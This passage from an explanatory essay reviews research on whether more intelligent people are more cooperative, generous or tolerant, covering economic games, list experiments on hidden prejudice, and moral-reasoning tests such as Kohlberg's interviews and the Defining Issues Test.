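Much of the gap between higher and lower scorers came from occasional lapses. After a round in which both partners had cooperated, players defected only about 2.5% of the time, but lower scorers did so more often, and one defection could reduce cooperation for the rest of a match. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. If anything, higher scorers punished a partner's defection more reliably.

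Defecting was also a poor way to make money. In the last five matches, an estimated 44% of the lower scorers defected in every round. Given how the others in their groups played, always defecting earned them about 29 units a round, while cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors would have earned about 36. Only 4% of the higher scorers always defected. Higher scorers decided faster and so got more practice, but at equal experience the figures were still 43% for lower scorers and 21% for higher scorers. A competent egoist in the lower scorers' place would have cooperated more, so their defections don't show that they were selfish.

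Two further treatments support this reading. In the stag hunt, a player who lets down a cooperating partner gets 25 instead of 48, so there is no immediate temptation to do so. Both sets of groups soon began cooperating and continued to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.5, cooperation is riskier. If intelligence made people generally more inclined to cooperate, the higher scorers should still have cooperated more, but cooperation was low in both sets of groups and the gap disappeared.

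The gap vanished, however, only after Proto and colleagues excluded one session in which higher scorers reached almost full cooperation. They call that session anomalous, but it was one of only four sessions of higher scorers, so leaving it out matters a lot. They estimate that 40% of higher scorers and 23% of lower scorers used some cooperative strategy in the last five matches. It is safer to say that the gap shrank a lot when cooperation became less profitable. That is still evidence against a fixed inclination to be nice, though a person with some concern for others would also respond to the risk that their partner won't cooperate.

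At the end, some participants rated two reasons for cooperating: that it felt like the right thing to do, and that it made them feel nice. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. People can easily embellish such answers, so this only modestly supports the view that the groups differed in skill rather than motive.

Proto and colleagues also sorted other students by personality. Groups high in agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round. The less agreeable groups then largely caught up, again excluding one unusual session. In this experiment, first-round cooperation therefore partly measured agreeableness, while cooperation half an hour later mostly measured what players had learned about their own interests.

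More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because conscientiousness includes caution and defecting is the safe choice. The paper's abstract describes the effects of agreeableness and conscientiousness as transitory. That description fits agreeableness better, because the less conscientious groups earned more over the whole session (41.6 units a round against 37.1).

### When players learn each other's scores

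Participants in these experiments did not know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) ran the same prisoner's dilemma with 100 participants in Germany and showed some of them a line marking their own test score and their partner's approximate score (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*).

This knowledge cut players' odds of opening a match with cooperation by about 70%, mainly because the higher scorer in each pair cooperated less. Lower scorers received the payoff of 12 more often. Later in the session, the higher scorers went back to cooperating after learning that defecting wasn't profitable.

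The simplest explanation is that the higher scorers were trying to exploit partners they took to be less able. In the journal version, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) instead emphasise distrust, with players expecting less cooperation from a lower-scoring partner and protecting themselves. Some distrust is reasonable, given the slips in the earlier experiment. But with δ = 0.75, defecting from the start makes sense only for someone who expects fewer than about one partner in six to be willing to cooperate, which is very pessimistic. Either way, the higher scorers' cooperation depended on what they believed about their partner.

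The same experiment included a game in which two players earn nothing unless they settle on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. When the favoured player got 48 and the other 25, higher scorers who knew the scores tried to force the outcome they preferred. When the split was 48 to 12, they gave way more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that the larger inequality helped the pair agree on who should yield. This pattern is hard to describe as either kind or unkind.

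*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) found more cooperation overall in groups that mixed abilities without revealing the scores than in groups separated by ability. In the mixed groups, lower scorers earned more and higher scorers earned less, although the higher scorers played harsher strategies than they did among themselves.

### One-shot games

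A one-shot game has no later rounds, so the selfish reason to cooperate disappears. If more intelligent people cooperate mainly because it benefits them, they should cooperate no more than others in one-shot games, and perhaps less.

*In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) looked for people who always act like the selfish calculator in economics textbooks. In the study, 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs played several games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money, if any, to give to a partner who has no say. Thirty-one of them kept everything in every round. They had high IQs and thought carefully before deciding. According to a passage PsyPost quotes from the study, they were less impulsive than even the most consistent cooperators.

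Even if all 31 belonged to the more intelligent half of the sample, they would make up only 14% of that half, so this doesn't mean that intelligent people are usually selfish. Yamagishi and colleagues also found 39 people who were almost as selfish but acted on impulse, so even keeping all the money can come from quite different ways of thinking.

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Of those who scored above the median on an intelligence test, 37% cooperated, compared with 53% of the rest. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. A regression using the exact scores did find a statistically significant relationship between intelligence and defection, but there was no sign of it within the higher-scoring half.

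Their explanation is that brighter people understand better that nobody will find out what they chose. To test this, they showed half the participants a projected video of another player, who occasionally looked up at the camera. The video could not affect anyone's anonymity, yet 56% cooperated in front of it, compared with 35% in front of a blank screen. The effect seemed larger among the lower scorers, though the difference was not statistically reliable. If the explanation is right, some people cooperate in one-shot games out of misplaced prudence, because they are protecting a reputation that isn't at stake.

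Their game was also more demanding than the one at Warwick. It paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 0 for being defected on and 1 each for mutual defection. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating costs the player 1.5 on average and gives the partner 3.5 more. The player therefore needs a w of at least 0.43 to cooperate, compared with 0.25 under the Warwick payoffs. Someone with a w of one third would cooperate in a single round at Warwick but defect in London.

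Players in dictator games don't have to guess what their partner will do. Ogawa, Kawamura and Matsushita (2018) claim in the title of their paper, *The Higher the Cognitive ability of, and/or the Younger, the Dictator*, that abler and younger people are more selfish. They had 259 Japanese adults decide how much of 2,000 yen to give away. Each extra correct answer on a 16-question reasoning test was associated with giving about 17 yen less, though this evidence is weak by the usual standards. After they allowed for age, the figure dropped to about 4 yen and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They found an effect again when they added separate terms for very high and very low scorers, but the term for high scorers was then associated with more giving.

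Older participants scored much lower on the test, and Matsumoto, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, found independently that older people were more generous among 408 Tokyo residents aged 20 to 59. Age may therefore explain why higher scorers gave less, so the Japanese dictator-game results are poor evidence that ability itself makes people selfish.

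Among American students, the link between ability and generosity depends on how ability is measured. In *Too smart to be selfish?*, Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2011) let students keep up to $10 in a dictator game, but had admissions-test scores for only 86 of them. Within that group, students with better grades kept more, about $1.20 for each extra grade point, while students with higher maths scores kept less. Verbal scores made no difference. In a second set of choices, each worth a few cents, students with better grades were more generous. Grades also reflect diligence and obedience to teachers, so they may not measure quite the same thing as the maths test, but a sample of 86 students is too small to support a theory.

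### Evidence that brighter people are more generous

Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) are usually cited for the opposite view. They had trainee truck drivers play a one-shot game in which a first player can send money to a second, who can then send some back. Proto and colleagues report that drivers with higher IQs sent more as first players and, as second players, returned more if the first player had been generous and less if not.

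Sending money first is partly a gamble on the other person's honesty, and people with higher IQs tend to be more willing to take small gambles. Kanazawa and Fontaine point out that the effect of IQ on first players stopped being significant once Burks and colleagues controlled for attitudes to risk. The second players' choices are harder to dismiss, because second players have nothing more to gain and give up whatever money they send back. Drivers with higher IQs still sent more back to a generous partner. Simple calculation of their own earnings can't explain this, but gratitude or a norm of returning favours might.

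The largest study comes from outside the laboratory. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) linked cognitive test scores to official records for 1.2 million Swedes. People with higher scores were more likely to give to charity, vote and own an environmentally friendly car. The association held even when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with each other, and income and education explained only a small part of it.

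This evidence is a better guide to how intelligent people generally behave than games in which a few hundred players divide small sums of money, but it is less informative about their reasons. Many people regard voting as a duty, neighbours can see which car someone drives, and the Swedish registers do not record donors' motives. Still, the finding that the more intelligent twin gives more to charity counts against the view that intelligence makes people selfish.

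The most comprehensive review of these games (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of six common games. It cannot settle the matter because it covered personality traits but not cognitive ability.

### Following a norm of fairness

Ogawa and colleagues found a much larger difference between places than between people of different ability. In Osaka, a big city, dictators gave away 30% of the money on average. In Nishikawa, a mountain town of about 5,000 people, they gave 46%. A manager at the town hall told the researchers that residents of a snowy, shrinking town have to clear snow and maintain irrigation together, so they tend to share things equally. The town hall had also helped recruit the participants, who may have felt they were among neighbours. Both explanations concern what people in Nishikawa expect of one another.

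The amounts people give are another reason to suspect a norm. In a dictator game, each yen given takes one yen from the giver and adds one to the partner's total. In the simple model used for the shopkeepers, anyone with a w below 1 should therefore give nothing, and anyone with a w above 1 should give everything. Hardly anyone gives everything, but many people give part, often half. Someone might divide the money because they valued each additional yen less, but 2,000 yen is too little to matter much to most adults' finances. Either a dislike of inequality or a rule that one ought to share would explain an equal split.

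Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) tested the second idea with their traffic-light task, in which waiting only loses money. In the standard games that followed, participants who had waited longer at the lights gave their partners more in the dictator game, and groups of such people were better at sustaining contributions to a common pot. If generosity came only from caring about the partner, we wouldn't expect obedience to a pointless rule to predict it. The correlation doesn't show that rule-following is the whole explanation, because the task doesn't measure respect for rules alone.

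John List (2007) varied the options in a dictator game. In the ordinary version, about seven in ten dictators gave something. When they could also take a dollar from their partner, only about a third gave anything, and when they could take up to five dollars, about one in ten did. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found that people gave less when they could also take money.

Concern for the partner alone would not normally produce this result. Someone who would rather give $1 than keep everything has no obvious reason to change their mind when taking becomes possible. But the new option changes how the choices look. Keeping everything is the meanest choice when people can only give, but it seems quite decent when they could also take the partner's money. Bardsley suspected that giving in the standard game is partly an artefact, because people who can only give will guess that the experiment is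 about giving.

According to *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, fairness norms rather than kindness probably drive giving in the dictator game. On this view, compassion matters more when people face someone's distress than when they divide money with a stranger.

### Confused players

Players may also cooperate because they misunderstand the game. In a typical public-goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes a token therefore gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. In a one-shot version, contributing makes sense only for someone with a w of at least 0.5 or a reason such as respect for a norm.

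Many people contribute more when the others do. Economists call them conditional cooperators, and often take them to be fair-minded people who are willing to do their part but don't want to be exploited. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) told participants that they were playing with computers and that no other person would benefit. The participants still divided into the same types seen in games between people. Some contributed nothing, and others matched the computers' contributions.

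How people played with computers also predicted how they played with humans. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that players who misunderstood how to earn the most money tended to cooperate more, and that the usual comprehension questions did not screen them out. A player who wrongly believes that the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute looks exactly like a conditional cooperator.

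Confusion would help explain why intelligence seems to have opposite effects in different games. In a one-shot game, a clear-headed selfish player defects, while a confused one may cooperate by mistake. In a long repeated game, the clear-headed player cooperates to keep a partner, while the confused one defects by mistake. Intelligence could therefore lower cooperation in one-shot games and raise it in repeated ones, even if everyone cared about the same things. This explanation doesn't fit Burks and colleagues' second players, since clear-headed selfish people would have sent nothing back.

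There is a good case that some social preferences remain once researchers allow for confusion. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) also compared computer partners with human ones, and people contributed about half as much when all their partners were computers. The other half of what they gave in the human groups presumably depended in some way on their partners being human. People might also match a computer's contribution out of habit, because matching others is often fair and sensible in ordinary life. That would be norm-following rather than simple confusion.

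Better evidence comes from a game that is hard to misunderstand. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, gave some players a fixed payment and let them choose how much their partner would get, so being generous cost them nothing. Players gave their partners more than in a dictator game, which suggests that they like others to do well, at least when it is free. But any w above zero is enough to produce that choice, so we learn little from it about what they would sacrifice.

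People's play also correlates with their feelings about others. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that people with more empathic concern and less emotional apathy made more prosocial choices across different tasks. Confusion would produce that pattern only if empathic people were also worse at understanding the instructions. But the links between character and play are modest. In the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, the strongest average correlation between any trait and prosocial behaviour was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation between players.

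## What do survey answers about moral questions measure?

Players in an experimental game lose money when they are generous, but survey respondents lose nothing by condemning racism, so their answers reveal little about what they would give up to oppose it.

Interviewers for the General Social Survey, which has run in the United States since 1972, have asked whether white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods. One white respondent might say no because she thinks segregation hurts the people it shuts out. Another might say no because everyone he respects says so, without having thought about it further. A third might think whites do have that right but say no so that the interviewer doesn't think badly of him. All three give the same answer, although only the third is lying. The second is sincere, but he would probably have sincerely given the opposite answer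 if he lived in a town that approved of segregation.

The respondent who lies is engaging in socially desirable responding, which is a form of prudence. According to *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction*, people distort their answers only if they believe both that someone can see and react to them and that one answer is clearly more acceptable than another. In the shopkeepers' decision rule, the interviewer's disapproval is the sanction S, and p is the chance that anyone learns what the respondent thinks. Researchers can bring p close to zero and still find out how common an opinion is.

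### How a list experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people would object to a neighbour of another race. In a list experiment, the researcher

1. divides the respondents at random into two groups;
2. shows the first group four harmless statements, such as "petrol costs too much", and asks each person how many they agree with, but not which ones;
3. shows the second group the same four statements plus the sensitive one, and asks the same question;
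4. subtracts the first group's average from the second group's.

Suppose the two groups agree with an average of 2.10 and 2.35 statements. They should agree with the four harmless statements about equally often, so the difference of 0.25 comes from the fifth, and about 25% of people agree with it. If only 15% agree when an interviewer asks outright, about 10% of people are hiding their view. Trussler's *Social Desirability Strategies* describes a real example by Kuklinski and colleagues, who found that racist attitudes persisted among white Southerners but not among white Northerners.

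To test whether educated people hide more, researchers do the subtraction separately for each level of education. These figures are invented:

| | Average, four statements | Average, five statements | Agree, by list | Agree, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 2.00 | 2.22 | 22% | 8% |
| Non-graduates | 2.20 | 2.48 | 28% | 23% |

When people are asked directly, graduates appear 15 percentage points more tolerant than non-graduates. The gap is only 6 points in the list experiment, so the other 9 come from graduates being more likely to hide intolerance when asked directly.

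These estimates are noisy because people's answers to the harmless statements vary a lot. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the four averages comes from 500 people, the margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 18 points. So a survey of 2,000 people could easily miss a real difference between graduates and others, or show one that doesn't exist.

### Do educated people hide their prejudices?

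Heerwig and McCabe (2009), in *Education and Social Desirability Bias*, ran an online list experiment on Americans' willingness to support a black presidential candidate. They found no sign that highly educated people systematically overstated their support, and if anything, less educated respondents exaggerated more.

In *The role of social desirability bias and racial/ethnic composition*, An (2015) found that better-educated respondents gave answers more favourable to immigration when asked directly about restricting it. An attributes most of this relationship to desirability bias.

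Some of the disagreement could be chance, because the method is noisy, and some could come from the difference in topics. Nearly every American knows which answer about a black candidate sounds better, so people at all levels of education have a reason to exaggerate their support. Immigration is more openly disputed, and graduates may be under more pressure from other graduates to sound welcoming. If so, whether educated people hide prejudice would depend on what their acquaintances disapprove of.

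Researchers can also test for double standards. Surveys of anti-Semitism often ask whether people agree that Jews have too much power in finance, and an educated respondent can easily spot the unacceptable answer. Greene, Cheng and Kingsbury (2021), in *Education and Anti-Semitism*, instead wrote two versions of each question, one applying a principle to a Jewish example and the other applying it to a non-Jewish one (The Jerusalem Post, *Educated people may actually be more antisemitic, Tablet Mag claims*). More educated respondents showed more bias against Jews, according to Southern Jewish Life's *Arkansas study suggests more education can lead to more anti-Jewish bias*.

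That result needs caution because the method works only if the two examples differ in nothing relevant except that one is Jewish, and such pairs are hard to find. *Seeing Double Standards* (2022), a blog post, argues that serious flaws in the method undermine the conclusions. It also says the published article ignored these flaws, even though the blogger had raised them with one of the researchers beforehand.

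Even a perfect list experiment would only detect lying. Someone who sincerely repeats what his friends think would give the same answer in complete privacy, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish him from someone who opposes segregation because she cares about the people it excludes.

### Which groups do people dislike?

If intelligence made people care more about others in general, more intelligent people should feel warmer towards most groups. Brandt and Crawford tested this with a representative sample of 5,914 Americans in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice* (2016). According to Stewart-Williams's *Intelligence and Prejudice*, they measured cognitive ability with a ten-word vocabulary test and prejudice with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

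People with lower scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups people don't choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were colder towards conservative and conventional groups, and towards groups people choose to join. Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You* lists Christian fundamentalists, big business, Christians in general, the Tea Party and the military among the groups that higher scorers disliked more. Overall, Brandt and Crawford found about equal bias at both ends of the ability range.

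An analysis of American election surveys from 1964 to 2012, published by Heterodox Academy, found that people with more education showed less ethnic and racial prejudice but more prejudice between liberals and conservatives. Growing political polarisation did not fully explain this pattern.

One of Stewart-Williams's readers objects that these dislikes are different in kind, because people can change their fundamentalist beliefs but not their skin colour. Someone who thinks fundamentalism does harm will naturally give fundamentalists a low rating, and may do so out of concern for the people harmed. Brandt and Crawford define prejudice as any negative evaluation of a group, justified or not, because it is difficult to prove that a dislike is unjustified. That definition is sensible for psychologists, but under it two people can be equally biased without being equally unfair.

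Dislike also isn't the same as intolerance. A person could rate fundamentalists at 10 degrees and still defend their right to preach. Earlier research by Bobo and Licari found that people with higher verbal ability were more tolerant of nonconformist groups.

Ability predicts which groups a person dislikes, so a researcher who asks only about ethnic minorities will find that intelligent people are less prejudiced, and one who asks only about soldiers and churchgoers will find that they are more prejudiced. Agreeableness, the personality trait that predicted first-round cooperation at Warwick, predicts dislike more broadly. *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2019), a later review, reports that less agreeable people were colder towards a wide range of groups, including high-status ones, but no colder towards robots or frogs.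 A general lack of goodwill towards people would produce that result, though Brandt and Crawford suggest that disagreeable people may instead pay less attention to norms against prejudice.

### Equality in principle and in practice

*Are Smart People Less Racist?* (Wodtke, 2016) compared what white Americans said about racial equality with the policies they supported. It used General Social Survey interviews from 1972 to 2010 and divided respondents into thirds by their scores on a ten-word vocabulary test.

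| Percentage of white respondents who | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| call black people lazy | 46 | 39 | 29 |
| say whites have no right to segregate neighbourhoods | 63 | 76 | 85 |
| support a law against discrimination in selling homes | 48 | 54 | 55 |
| support busing children to integrate schools | 27 | 20 | 22 |
| support racial preferences in hiring | 15 | 8 | 13 |

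High scorers were much more likely to reject segregation in principle, but only slightly more likely to support a law against it in housing. After Wodtke controlled for education, family background and other differences, ability no longer predicted support for that law, and respondents with higher scores were less likely to support busing and hiring preferences.

Wodtke thinks this fits the sociologist Mary Jackman's theory about education. In her theory, sophisticated members of a dominant group drop crude prejudice because it provokes resistance, and defend their advantages with respectable principles such as individual merit. They may do this without consciously planning to.

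People may also oppose busing because they dislike government compulsion or doubt that busing helps black children. Wodtke tested the first possibility by looking at environmental policy, where higher-ability respondents were more willing to accept higher taxes and laws that restrict individuals and businesses. So they don't object to compulsion in general. But someone could consistently accept limits on pollution and still object to the government choosing a child's school.

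To test for self-interest, Wodtke looked at people with more at stake. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher in ability, about two more correct words, had about 24% lower odds of supporting busing if they were parents of school-age children and 15% lower odds if they were not. For hiring preferences, the figures were about 34% for people who were neither working nor retired and 6% for most others. These results are only weak evidence of self-interest. The difference between parents and others was no longer statistically significant when Wodtke compared thirds instead of exact scores. Parents also have more reason than other people to find out whether busing works, which could explain their answers.

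The decision rule for the shopkeepers suggests a less sinister explanation than Jackman's. Supporting busing, unlike condemning segregation, may mean a long bus ride for one's own child, and a parent's concern for other children has to outweigh that. Two parents with the same modest concern for others could both endorse equality but differ over busing because one sees more clearly how it would burden her family, and the survey would then be measuring a difference in foresight.

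Wodtke also compared generations. Among whites born around 1910, ability had no relationship with calling black people lazy, but among those born around 1970, each additional standard deviation of ability was associated with about 26% lower odds of doing so. He argues that whites with higher ability dropped such views once society came to see them as offensive.

However, the survey began in 1972, so even the oldest respondents answered after the civil rights movement. If clever people merely told interviewers what had become acceptable, clever 70-year-olds should have done so too. The pattern fits better with people keeping the norms they absorbed in their youth, which would make the later generations' answers sincere. The pattern also has exceptions, since cleverer members of the 1910 generation were already more likely to reject segregated neighbourhoods and schools in principle.

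### Education and anti-Semitism in different countries

If education makes people tolerant by teaching them to think, it should do so nearly everywhere. Frederick Weil tested this in *The Variable Effects of Education on Liberal Attitudes* (1985), using surveys from the United States, West Germany, France and Austria on attitudes toward Jews.

*Survey Findings on Antisemitism* (Weil, 1990) reports that education reduced political anti-Semitism, such as the belief that Jews have too much influence, most in the United States and least in Austria, with West Germany and France in between. Weil explains the differences by how long each country had been a liberal democracy and how religiously diverse it was. He also cites Eastern European samples in which education made no difference to anti-Semitism or was associated with more of it. On his account, schools pass on the official values of the society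 that runs them.

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of long-standing democracy from that of religious diversity, since the United States had both and Austria had neither. But the variation among them is hard to explain if tolerance comes from education alone. Tolerant teenagers may stay in school longer, but they don't choose which country they grow up in.

High status did not guarantee tolerance in West Germany either. In a 1965 survey of professionals, 18% of lawyers and 16% of doctors said the country's Jewish federation had too much political influence, compared with 6% of Protestant clergy and 3% of Catholic clergy. But in a 1974 survey, anti-Semitism was 35 percentage points lower among university graduates than among people with only basic schooling, so a "middling" effect could still be large.

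Newer evidence covers far more of the world. Dartmouth's *Antisemitism study education does not necessarily increase tolerance* (2024) reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and two colleagues analysed surveys from more than 100 countries. Like Weil, they concluded that education does not necessarily increase tolerance.

### The cultural mediation hypothesis

One explanation for these patterns is that intelligent people are quicker to notice and adopt the views their surroundings reward. This is the cultural mediation hypothesis, associated with Woodley's *Are high-IQ individuals deficient in common sense* (2010). Woodley was responding to Bruce Charlton's claim that very clever people hold foolish opinions about society because they overanalyse problems that common sense could solve. In the summary reproduced by *Do the smartest people lack common sense*, Woodley suggests that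 such opinions work as costly signals of altruism, meaning displays that convince others because they would be hard to fake. A professor could therefore gain a reputation for kindness by expressing generous opinions, whether or not the professor is kind.

Several findings fit the hypothesis. Wodtke notes that studies from around 1950, before the norms about race had changed, found only weak links between ability and ethnocentrism, and that several of the highest-ability samples were among the most ethnocentric. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) reports that among parents who had attended college, higher ability strongly predicted rejecting traditional norms, and that more schooling strengthened the link.

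Trust in other people shows a similar pattern. *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, a study of 24,140 people in the United Kingdom, tested whether childhood disadvantage changes the link between intelligence and trust. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* says that intelligence may have fewer opportunities to lead to trust in harsh surroundings, where people are less likely to benefit from trusting others. The link was also much weaker in poorer countries than in rich ones.

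The hypothesis can explain too many results if researchers decide which views were locally rewarded after seeing the results. Most Americans don't penalise respect for Christians or soldiers, so a supporter of the hypothesis has to say that what matters is approval within clever people's social circles. To test this properly, researchers would have to measure which views those circles approve of first, and then check whether ability predicts those views.

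The hypothesis would be less plausible if intelligent people held the same moral views in societies that reward opposite ones, or if they tended to adopt unpopular views early and were punished for it. *Who Are the "Clever Sillies"?* (2015) distinguishes people who originate unusual ideas from academics who take them up once they are popular. The hypothesis describes the followers well, but originators can't be copying a view that nobody around them holds yet. Weil's evidence is mixed. The hypothesis predicts that educated people will be more anti-Semitic in a society that rewards anti-Semitism, but some of his Eastern European samples showed no effect of education in either direction.

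Learning can also change attitudes sincerely. Someone who meets immigrants at school, or studies how segregation worked, may come to think differently for good reasons, and intelligent people may learn such things faster. Wodtke accepts that he can't rule this out for the civil rights movement, although he doubts that intelligent whites didn't know how their country treated black people. But a person can know that discrimination exists without having heard a victim describe it or had to answer an argument against it.

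The best evidence that schooling changes attitudes comes from laws that forced teenagers to stay in school longer. PoliSciData summarises a study of six such reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. People whom the reforms kept in school were less hostile to immigration later in life, and this can't be because tolerant teenagers had chosen more education. The extra schooling could have worked through lessons, classmates or better jobs, so we can't tell from the result whether those people came to care more about immigrants or joined social circles that disapproved of hostility to immigrants. Both may well have happened. Most people get their moral views partly from others, and they can still be willing to make sacrifices for a view they learned from friends.

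### Weaker endorsement of every moral value

Two British studies by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found that more intelligent people endorsed all the moral values measured less strongly. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that the first study recruited 802 people, 463 of whom returned about two weeks later for tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. The second study, which was preregistered, had 857 participants.

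In two studies by Zakharin and Bates, participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which has 36 items, each answered on a five-point scale (*The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*). It separately scores care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. In both studies, more intelligent participants tended to score lower on all six, though the associations were modest. Zakharin and Bates had considered other possibilities, including that intelligence would strengthen care and equality and weaken the rest. They interpret the result as support for a "morality suppression model". One explanation is that analytic thinking dampens the emotional reactions behind moral judgements.

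A lower score need not mean weaker values. Suppose two people care equally about suffering and would give the same amount to a famine appeal. One chooses 5 for a statement such as "we should always help people in distress". The other thinks of someone who doesn't want help, and chooses 4. If she is this careful throughout, all six of her scores will be a point lower, and she will appear less moral. Wodtke found something similar with his questions about race, where more able respondents preferred the middle of the scale and less able ones gave more extreme answers in both directions.

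Caution about strong statements would lower all six scores, which is what happened. Researchers could check for it by subtracting each person's average across the six from each score. Someone with 4 for care, 2 for purity and an average of 3 would get +1 and −1. These show that the person puts care above purity, but not how much morality matters to them overall.

A much larger study, of more than 15,000 Australian adults, found a different pattern. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that more intelligent participants were more likely to endorse benevolence (concern for people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone else), and less likely to endorse security, tradition and conformity. Researchers often score such surveys relative to each person's average, which would remove a general reluctance to agree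 strongly and could explain part of the contrast with Britain.

The results from the two countries are more consistent for traditional values. In the British studies, people with higher verbal ability were especially unlikely to endorse purity, which covers bodily sanctity and traditional moral boundaries. A religious conservative might see this as a moral loss, while a liberal might see it as the removal of a prejudice, and a correlation can't show who is right.

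## What do moral-reasoning tests measure?

Survey interviewers record whether people reject segregation but rarely ask why. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg spent his career studying the reasons people give for their moral judgments. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, retells his best-known story. A woman is dying, and the druggist who discovered a medicine for her illness charges twice what her husband, Heinz, can raise. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the money, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done it and scored their reasoning, paying little attention to whether they answered yes or no.

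### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg sorted people's explanations of their moral judgments into six stages, which *Measuring Moral Judgment* (Elm and Weber, 1994) summarises. At stage 1 an action is wrong if it brings punishment, and at stage 2 it is right if it serves one's own needs, perhaps through a trade of favours. At stage 3 people judge an action by whether it pleases or helps others and wins their approval, and at stage 4 by whether it upholds the law and social order. At stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called postconventional, people judge the laws themselves. Stage 5 judgments rest on individual rights and fair procedures for changing the rules, and stage 6 judgments rest on principles people have chosen and would apply to everyone. Kohlberg believed that people move up through the stages in order without skipping any, and that the later stages are better.

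The lower stages resemble the motives in the shopkeepers' decision rule. Stages 1 and 2 are mostly prudence, stage 4 is close to respect for rules, and stage 3 mixes kindness with a wish for approval. Two people who both say that Heinz should obey the law can therefore end up at different stages. Elm and Weber note that someone who worries about going to jail is reasoning at stage 2, while someone who worries about social order is reasoning at stage 4. Both would have clean records in a crime register. Kohlberg's interview is designed to tell them apart, but it relies on people giving the reasons that actually move them, and a burglar may be able to explain quite well why a society needs property law.

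### Scoring a famine

The psychologist James Rest doubted that people can explain their own moral thinking. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) points out that Kohlberg's interviewees tended to sound like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory Kohlberg had used to define stage 6, and that people interviewed by Carol Gilligan, a feminist critic of Kohlberg, sounded like feminists. In 1974 Rest first published an alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a multiple-choice test that asks people to recognise important considerations instead of producing them. Recognising them is easier, and the DIT finds postconventional reasoning much more often than Kohlberg's interviews did. Researchers still use the DIT, and some have given it to language models.

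Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, print one story from the revised test. Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving, and a rich man in his village is hoarding food to sell when the price rises. Mustaq thinks about stealing a little of it. Respondents say how strongly they favour his taking the food, rate 12 considerations for importance, and then rank the four most important. Rest and colleagues don't print a scoring key beside the story, but their definitions make most of the considerations easy to place. Here are eight of them, mostly in paraphrase:

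| Consideration | Likely type |
|---|---|
| Does Mustaq have the courage to risk getting caught? | Personal interests |
| Wouldn't any loving father steal for his family? | Personal interests |
| Shouldn't people uphold the community's laws? | Maintaining norms |
| What values will social cooperation rest on? | Postconventional |
| Would stealing do more good overall? | Postconventional |
| Do laws stand in the way of a basic claim that everyone has? | Postconventional |
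| Does private property exist to let the rich exploit the poor? | Anti-establishment |
| "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" | Meaningless |

The last one is a trap for people who choose whatever sounds lofty.

The traditional score is the P score. A respondent's first choice carries 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, so each story offers 10 points, and

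P = 100 × points on postconventional items ÷ points available.

Suppose one respondent ranks the basic claim first, social cooperation second, the community's laws third and the loving father fourth. She earns 4 + 3 = 7 points out of 10. Another ranks the laws first, the loving father second, the risk of getting caught third and the overall good fourth, and earns 1. If they ranked items this way in all five stories, their P scores would be 70 and 10. Adults in general average about 40, according to Western Sydney University's *What is the P score?* The choice of what Mustaq should do isn't scored, so both respondents may have said that he should leave the food alone. A newer score, N2, also rises when people rate the personal-interest items lower than the postconventional ones.

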